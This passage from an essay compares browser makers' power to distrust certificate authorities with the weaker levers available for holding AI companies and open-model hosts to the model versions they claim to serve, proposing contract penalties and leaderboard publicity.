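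Browser makers can impose a penalty that large. When they stop trusting a certificate authority, its certificates become nearly worthless, and DigiNotar collapsed after all the major browsers stopped trusting it. They have much less power over an authority they never trusted. Firefox had never accepted Fina's certificates, and Fina left a Mozilla representative's detailed questions unanswered for more than a month, though it had agreed to a new audit within weeks when its regulator asked.

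AI companies have no equivalent of the browser makers. Governments and other large customers could come closest by writing penalties into their contracts, such as a refund and the right to cancel if a served version doesn't match the log. The contract should name who will judge a dispute and give that person access to the weights.

Publicity will probably work better against hosts of open models than against Alder's company. A customer who sees a host near the bottom of Moonshot's leaderboard can get the same model from another host the same day, but a customer who leaves Alder's company would have to give up Alder.
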